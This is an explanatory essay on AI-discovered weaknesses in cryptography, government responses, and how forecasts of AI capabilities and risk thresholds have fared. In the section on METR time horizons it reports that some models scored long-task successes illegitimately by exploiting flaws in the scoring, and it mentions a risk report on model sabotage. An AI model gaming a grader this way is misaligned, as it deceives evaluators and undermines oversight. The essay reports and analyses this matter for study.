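On November 30, Anthropic published four papers with results found by an internal research version of Claude. Three support the security of lattice cryptography. The fourth describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the NIST standards for agreeing on a shared key and for signing.

Lattice schemes of this type hide a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is x = 2 and y = 5, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. Then 3x + 4y is 9 and 6x + y is 0. Alice adds 1 to the first result, subtracts 1 from the second, and publishes 10 and 16. An eavesdropper who solves the equations as if they were exact wrongly gets x = 5 and y = 3. With only two unknowns she could try every pair, but with hundreds of unknowns nobody knows a fast way to remove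 the errors. Removing them amounts to finding the grid point closest to a given position in hundreds of dimensions, and mathematicians call such a grid a lattice.

Publishing hundreds of unrelated equations would make the keys very long, so ML-KEM groups its unknowns into blocks of 256 and derives many equations from one short list of numbers by a fixed rule. This structure gives "structured" lattices their name, and the new attack exploits it. For a fixed number of blocks of length n, the attack takes n^O(log n) steps, which grows far more slowly than the exponential time of earlier attacks.

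With n = 256, the expression n^(log n) is 256^8, or 2^64, and a well-funded attacker could carry out that many ordinary steps. But the O stands for an unstated constant that multiplies the exponent, and a constant of 16 would turn 2^64 into 2^1024. CIRG used AI models to refine the attack and estimate how many operations it would take. The estimate is far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA and on assumptions that favor the attacker. The older attacks take far fewer operations, but still too many to carry out. Larger versions of the standards keep the block length at 256 and add more blocks, so the new attack would take even more operations against them.

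Anthropic said that the papers had no practical consequences for present systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon and leaves open whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. Attacks on discrete logarithms set a worrying precedent. In 2013, a method whose running time grew at a similar rate led to the complete break of a proposed curve a year later. However, that curve depended on a field with thousands of bits, which was large enough for slow growth to make a difference, and a block of 256 may be too small for that.

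The group advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, at the highest security level their systems can support. It also recommended hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and urged NIST to standardize more alternatives, even if less efficient.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It explained that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. On the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement for a wider audience, in which they described no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including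 Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice to migrate. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti as calling an NSA warning of this kind "quite rare".

At first reporters could not tell whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noticed that the NSA had mentioned several companies and had left the lattice standards unchanged. British officials confirmed on December 3 that an undisclosed discovery existed, according to a report in The Register quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI settled the question on December 5 with a joint statement that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

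| Question | Public answer by December 7 |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | researchers at Anthropic and at OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| When? | "in recent months"; the companies withhold the exact dates |
| Where is the flaw? | in the mathematics, not in faulty software |
| Which algorithms does it affect? | withheld, except that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected |
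| How does the attack work? | withheld |
| What would an attack cost? | withheld |

On December 3, NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's results. It did not name the weakened algorithms either. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this silence made people panic, and that a rushed migration will cost more and disrupt more systems than a planned one. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that investors sold Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, and bought shares in cybersecurity companies.

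The government has also tried to control further discoveries. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and Google's work reportedly nearly stopped in November. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to make such decisions.

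A pause by three American companies would gain time only if others could not soon find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, although the two did not say whether they had found the same ones. The weakest of the five models on the July benchmark broke 65% of the Tier 1 schemes, and one of the five, GLM-5.2, is free to download. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, expects the restrictions to help for a few months, until open models catch up. Even the companies' joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from similar discoveries. Secrecy still has some value, because defenders need those few months to replace their systems.

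### Guesses about the affected algorithms

Outsiders have tried to infer from the NSA's advice which algorithms are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptographic library of the programming language Go, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. He notes that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but did not list RSA. The agency also accepted 3072-bit RSA and P-384 as temporary measures. He thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a better quantum algorithm would pose little danger without a quantum computer to run it.

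Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident about what the same list shows. The NSA's guidance of May 2025 already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits for these systems, so the agency would probably have written the same list even if nobody had found a new attack. This is a strong objection, because the list is Valsorda's main evidence. But it doesn't explain another change. The NSA had opposed hybrid schemes, and it has now accepted one because so much software already supports it. That is evidence that the agency is in a hurry, but it does not identify the weak algorithm.

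The other clues are weaker. Schneier reported that a source he considers reliable had told him P-256, the most common 256-bit curve, was broken, but he did not know the details. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, an internet company, wrote that it had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. This may have been cautious advice rather than a description of the finding. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance never describes the listed algorithms as broken.

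"Broken" also covers a wide range of dangers. An attack on a 256-bit curve should take about 2^128 steps. At Amazon's 2018 price of $4,500 for finding a DES key, $100 million buys about 2^70 key tests, and a step in an attack on a curve takes more computation than a key test. A new method could therefore remove 40 or 50 bits of security, which cryptographers would consider a disaster, and still be too expensive for nearly everyone. A government with custom chips could afford more steps. Valsorda notes that the agencies' phrase "immediate and widespread" would fit an attack that only a few organizations can pay for. It would also fit one that nobody can pay for yet.

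The hybrid that the NSA now accepts combines ML-KEM with X25519, one of the curves Valsorda suspects. If he is right, most of the hybrid's security would come from ML-KEM. Martin reports that ML-KEM, usually paired with an older algorithm, protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare. A weak curve would remove the backup for that traffic and the main protection for the other 30%.

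The companies have searched both post-quantum schemes and the older RSA and elliptic-curve schemes, and by their account the weaknesses that worry the government are in the older ones. The NSA recommended post-quantum schemes as the remedy. This initially surprised Schneier, because cryptographers have studied the newer schemes less, which should make them more vulnerable to AI cryptanalysis. His worry is reasonable as a general expectation, and the lattice papers give it some support.

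### Who had forecast it

In July, CryptanalysisBench warned that AI cryptanalysis "may soon match, and in places exceed" the published state of the art. The models tested in the paper had already exceeded it in a few places, and by the end of November an AI model had shown that the quantum security of some structured lattices grows much more slowly with size than experts had believed. The warning was right about the direction and roughly right about the speed. But "may soon" gives no date or probability, so the forecast would have been hard to call wrong if nothing had happened.

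AI Frontiers published a bolder warning on September 9. It argued that AI had done well at mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers and use them as a training signal, and that AI would do well at cryptanalysis for the same reason. Companies could train models on weakened ciphers and gradually make the ciphers harder to break, and the models could follow far more leads than the few hundred people who study any one kind of post-quantum scheme. The article predicted that intelligence agencies would probably keep the results secret, and that a company that broke public-key encryption might have to promise silence.

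Twelve weeks later much of this had happened. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details have sworn secrecy. The article was too pessimistic in warning that the public might never learn of such a discovery, since the government announced this one itself, though without the details. The worst outcome it warned of, that AI would find a way to break every public-key scheme, has not happened. Outsiders cannot tell how much notice the article gave, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not revealed whether they already had their findings in September.

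Official dates did worse. On October 27, Moody and colleagues published NIST's 2030 and 2035 dates for phasing out RSA and elliptic curves. According to Soghoian, NIST announced on December 3 that it was reviewing whether the old standards were still adequate and would soon issue an earlier timetable. The October dates were meant for a threat from quantum computers. They failed for the same reason the 2001 key-size tables failed for SHA-1, which is that they left out the kind of attack that arrived. If Anthropic's research did stop in October at the NSA's request, the NSA may already have been worried about AI cryptanalysis when NIST published a timetable that did not allow for it.

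Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own deadlines forward by more. They had planned to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. In Mosca's terms, they are shortening y, the time the migration takes, because z, the time until someone can break the old schemes, no longer depends only on quantum computers.

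Base rates would have given little warning. Laplace's rule puts the chance of a break in a single year at about 4% for either RSA or elliptic curves, and about 2% for McEliece. If breaks were independent, the chance of both in the same year would be less than one in a thousand. McEliece fell below its required level in August, and if the usual guesses are right, RSA or elliptic curves have now done so too. The coincidence looks larger than it was because this pair was chosen after the event. Still, the most likely explanation is that the breaks were not independent. AI models greatly increased the effort put into attacking every scheme at once, and Laplace's rule doesn't account for that because it uses only a scheme's age.

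Victor Miller's 1986 forecast that index calculus would not work on elliptic curves may still hold, since a new attack on 256-bit curves would refute it only if it used that method. Scoring any of these forecasts properly will require the dates, methods and costs that the companies are withholding. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which schemes they attacked without success and how much effort they spent on each, information that is even rarer.

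## How forecasts of AI capability have scored

AI companies are withholding the details of their newest attacks on cryptography, but they publish test results for many other abilities. Several groups have collected predictions of those results for specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened. Most forecasters expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did. Their predictions about AI's effects outside the tests were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

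### What the thresholds specify

Forecasters have to define a dangerous capability before they can predict it, and AI developers' capability thresholds are among the most detailed definitions available. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team developing a new weapon could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

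The threshold for AI research is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one year. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a doubled pace means a gain of about 81-fold. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

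OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set thresholds in the same two fields and also for hacking, which Anthropic's policy leaves out. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, one way to reach the top level for AI research is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

Whether a model has crossed one of these lines is largely a matter of judgment. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision. The policy requires an outside review if a model has crossed the AI-research threshold and the public version of the report omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request one in other cases.

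Developers have often acted before they were sure that a model had crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower biological threshold, and in July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it found a crossing increasingly hard to rule out and thought its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". In August 2026 OpenAI's doubts about Astra led it to find that the model had crossed the threshold.

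This approach has the same advantage as Mosca's rule for replacing encryption. A developer only needs to know whether it can rule out that a model is already dangerous, not when one will become dangerous.

### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic declared its AI-research threshold met based on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position changed. In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. On October 26, it warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

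METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had meanwhile examined the unredacted August assessment and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking they had not.

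A broader study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how fast the company's models were improving. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Because that range includes values above and below a threshold of two, the data could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, judged from the published report that it already had.

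On November 10 Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The previous day it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the November 10 announcement concerned a trend rather than a single model. On November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

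A company has good reason to let its expectations count, because a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) measures the products of past research, and waiting for the results means learning of an acceleration late. But nobody outside Anthropic can score the forecast behind the November decision, because the company did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster.

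### Extending METR's time horizon

METR also produces the most widely used trend line in AI forecasting. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. It then fitted a curve for each model showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its chance of success is 50%. A model that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and hardly any day-long ones has a time horizon of one hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of current results, also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires more reliability.

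In early 2025 the best models had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes. The researchers found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, which is a little more than a threefold increase each year. Extending that line by a year gives

50 minutes × 2^(12/7) ≈ 164 minutes,

or 2.7 hours, for early 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. METR had changed some of its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough, but even the lower end of its uncertainty range, 5.3 hours, is about twice the prediction. The seven-month line does not reach 12 hours until the spring of 2027, so it was more than a year too late.

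A forecast that assumed faster growth would have been more accurate. A doubling every four months gives a time horizon of 6.7 hours for early 2026, which is inside the uncertainty range. The original researchers had noticed that the pace might have increased in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. By October 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days (range 104 to 158), or sevenfold growth a year, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

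Ajeya Cotra made a more careful extrapolation in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. The horizon needed to double only once more in the remaining ten months to reach her median.

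The time horizon line predicted too little progress, whereas the line of factoring records predicted too much after 2010. Nothing in either line indicated that the pace would change.

The measurements have also become less certain. The longest tasks take people days to complete, so METR has fewer of them and has sometimes had to estimate the human time. Cotra noted that the estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could complete nearly all the tasks in the test. Reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were not legitimate, for instance because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

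*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. A forecaster can therefore trust the slope of the trend line more than its height. At a doubling time of 129 days, an error of that size in the height moves the forecast date for reaching any fixed horizon by about five months.

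In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update for METR with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure", referring to these capabilities.

### A jump in hacking ability

A trend line can have the right slope and still miss a single model far ahead of it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. Some critics thought this was exaggerated. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and drew a straight line through the results since early 2025. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5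 was about three months ahead.

Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch found it much harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was also better at finding flaws. Among 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in computing credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

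A developer who had planned safeguards from the trend would have been about seven months late for this model. The estimate also depended on which tests Epoch used. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, so the difference between them became clear only when researchers released harder ones.

### Surveys and tournaments

Asking many people avoids relying on one trend, but their forecasts have mostly been too low as well. An early exception was a survey of 352 AI researchers, who predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, *Through a Glass Darkly*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, reported a first impression that the experts had got it "just right". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, examined a later forecasting tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus and found that participants had underestimated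 progress on benchmarks.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). About half of the 169 participants were subject experts and half were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. When the institute scored the early questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

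The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed predictions for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analyzed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were far from typical. The table compares their median forecasts with the results. Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did.

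| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
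| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

Participants forecast the benchmarks well except for Cybench, where they expected little more than half of the actual gain. Some assumed that companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30% too low at the median, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high, so the errors largely cancelled out. All the participants were forecasting the same outcome on each question, so one surprising result could fall outside many of their ranges at once. The 57.7% for revenue in the last column therefore reflects one shared mistake more than dozens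 of separate ones.

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings, which is closer to forecasting a threshold. The median participant gave a 60% chance of a rise for hacking, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to establish that the participants lacked skill, but their worst miss was on the most dangerous subject. Many had argued that models could not invent truly new weapons, which was one way to earn the rating. They failed to foresee the other way, which was for models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI points to a study from the same year in which superforecasters and biology experts also drastically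 underestimated how much help models could give.

A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. A forecast about a threshold can become impossible to score when the developer changes the threshold. Cryptographers rarely have this problem, because a target such as factoring a 1024-bit number doesn't depend on a company's definitions.

### Eighteen months of misses

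In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared a wide range of forecasts, including his own, with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. The table gives some of the forecasts he reviewed.

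| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score of 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most members of a forecasting panel | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
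| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI produced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, less than two years after the survey in the first row and about 28 years before the median date given by the researchers surveyed. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

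Todd traced his error on FrontierMath partly to the way he thought about percentages. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of solving a problem. FrontierMath scores went from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025, which is about five doublings of the odds. Another nine months at that rate gives about 90% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But a forecaster who started from o3's 24%, announced in a month when the record still stood at 2%, would have counted only one doubling in 2025 and predicted about 54%. The method works only if the starting point is right, and a single new model had raised it more than tenfold in a few weeks.

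One wrong belief about the general pace of progress would produce most of these misses, so they are not independent evidence. A model that improves at mathematics usually improves at programming too, and better models bring in more revenue. Todd explained that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. If progress had slowed, the same forecasts might all have been too high. The record shows that forecasters reacted too slowly to one acceleration, and it is weaker evidence that they will always underestimate progress.

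*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario forecasting very fast progress, was published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others in April 2025. In it, a leading AI company begins wide use of AI systems that program better than its best engineers in March 2027. The scenario followed the path its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later because progress could be delayed by more years than it could be sped up.

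FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* reports that Kokotajlo's median slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032 during 2025, partly because progress had been slightly slower than they expected. In April 2026 both forecasters moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2028 and mid-2030. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed a more cautious estimate to the original project, moved its date from 2032 to 2031.

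Kokotajlo and Lifland made the change mainly because they now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. Those doublings would take 41 months at the slower rate and 30 at the faster one, so shortening the assumed doubling time by a month and a half moves the date almost a year earlier. Lenstra's dates for 2048-bit RSA were similarly sensitive to his assumptions.

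Nobody can score the median dates until such a system exists, but some details of the scenario can already be checked. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate that events overall had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Two weeks later, Mowshowitz read METR's study of Anthropic as putting AI research several months ahead of the scenario. Someone who had dismissed the scenario as too aggressive would have been further off than the scenario itself on most of what can be checked so far.

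### From test scores to harm

A high score on a hacking test does not mean that a model will cause damage, just as a break of a cipher need not be practical. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated attacks with many steps, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models. But as the journalist Quinn pointed out, the tests could not show whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. GPT-5.5, which matched an early version of Mythos Preview on hacking tests, went on general sale without causing a catastrophe.

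Benchmarks also favor tasks with answers that a program can check, because companies can train models on those more easily. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a different kind of work in METR's November update. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

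*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark trends with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the trends implied tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google observed. Naam argues that this gap discredits forecasts that models will soon do a year's work on their own. The gap is strong evidence against reading a time horizon as the length of any job a model can finish. It is weaker evidence about the threshold for AI research, because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed even though models still fail at much of the work.

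Forecasts about society have erred in both directions. Participants in the AI Digest survey underestimated revenue by almost half, but they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026.

Predictions of harm are also hard to score because people may act on them. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. A forecast of widespread damage from the model in 2026 would have counted as a miss if no such damage had followed, even if the restriction had prevented it.

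## Which cryptographic methods carry over to AI

Cryptographers' methods for forecasting breaks work only under certain conditions, each of which AI only partly meets. Estimating the computation needed for a break requires a known attack with countable steps. A trend in records is useful only if the effort behind them is fairly steady, and a base rate requires a set of similar cases.

### Pricing an ability

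Exhaustive search is certain to find a DES key, so a forecaster can count the steps it requires. No known procedure is certain to produce a model that can design a new weapon, so there are no equivalent steps to count. The nearest substitute is the amount of computing used in training. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. A developer that uses ten times as much computing, with methods three times as efficient, raises effective compute thirtyfold.

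A developer can't tell from this number what a model will be able to do. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through general measures, such as how well a model predicts text, but particular abilities don't always improve in step with those measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research, gives the example of adding large numbers. Models suddenly became much better at it when people prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as they grew. An estimate based on training compute would have missed this because only the prompt had changed.

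The price of a completed task is closer to what Wiener calculated for DES and Walker for SHA-1. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attack small simulated company networks, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. At that rate, one success takes an average of 1.7 attempts, or at most about 170 million tokens, which can be converted to dollars at the price of tokens. A real attack would cost more, because nobody was defending these networks and the model started with access to them.

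Like Wiener's design, such a figure can show that an attack is affordable, but a failed test doesn't prove that an attack is infeasible. AISI limits its standard hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Its network tests allow 40 times as much, and AISI thinks results would probably keep improving with a larger budget. A forecaster who took the standard results as the most a model could do would repeat Rivest's mistake of treating the work one method requires as the minimum for any method.

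### Extending trends while effort grows

Factoring records fell behind their trend line after 2009, partly because effort grew more slowly than before. In AI, spending is rising and models do a growing share of the research, so extrapolating from past results is more likely to give a date that is too late. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend as well.

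If any one model is left out, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI had just revised its estimate by much more, from 8 months to 4.7. The range shows how well the line fits past results, and anyone who used it as the margin of error for a forecast would be far too confident.

Whether AI progress has accelerated depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures. On three, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, brought a one-time jump and then progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth showed no acceleration.

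If spending levels off, today's trend will overestimate future progress, as the factoring line did. In its November study of Anthropic, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, according to a summary by Globaia. But METR had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and warned that it might be missing some. A forecaster can guard against both overestimating and underestimating progress by publishing two dates, one from the long-run trend and one from the recent faster trend, and preparing for the earlier one.

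AI tests also become too easy within a few years, whereas a factoring challenge can be made harder by using a longer number. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates that the language test GLUE could distinguish between leading models for about two years and the general-knowledge test MMLU for roughly four. SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix software, seems on track to last two. When models get nearly everything right on a test, forecasters have to start a new trend line on a harder one, with few data points.

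### Whether past jumps form a class

Bernstein could calculate failure rates for NIST's competition because 69 submissions entered it together under the same rules. The rate of jumps in technology is harder to calculate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century's progress at the previous rate. These events show that such jumps happen, but not how common they are, because the researchers mostly chose cases that looked likely to contain a jump, as AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges.

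The rate also depends on what counts as one case. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *A prior for technological discontinuities*, someone who had worked on the investigation compared its results with the post's list of technologies. Three of the seven clear candidates that appeared in both had a large jump, which is over 40%, compared with the post's estimate of 32%. But the commenter thought the true rate was substantially lower, because each category, such as robotics, contains many technologies, and most of them may have progressed smoothly.

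Jumps within AI are more alike, but there are very few of them. The two clearest recent candidates are the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 and Mythos Preview's hacking results in April 2026. Forecasters identified both in hindsight, so they can't calculate a useful yearly rate from them. But Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, and a planner can allow for another surprise of that size without predicting when it will come.

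### Safety buffers

The AI counterpart of a cipher's security margin is the safety buffer, the gap between the level of ability that sets off an alarm and the level that would be dangerous. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed to design tests with a sixfold buffer in effective compute and to repeat them after every fourfold increase in that compute.

In the worst case, a model is just below the alarm level at one test and could be at nearly four times that level by the next, leaving a factor of only 1.5 before the danger level. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the example rate in Anthropic's current policy, the full buffer between the alarm and danger levels lasts about ten months and the worst-case remainder a little over two. At twice that pace, they last about five months and one month.

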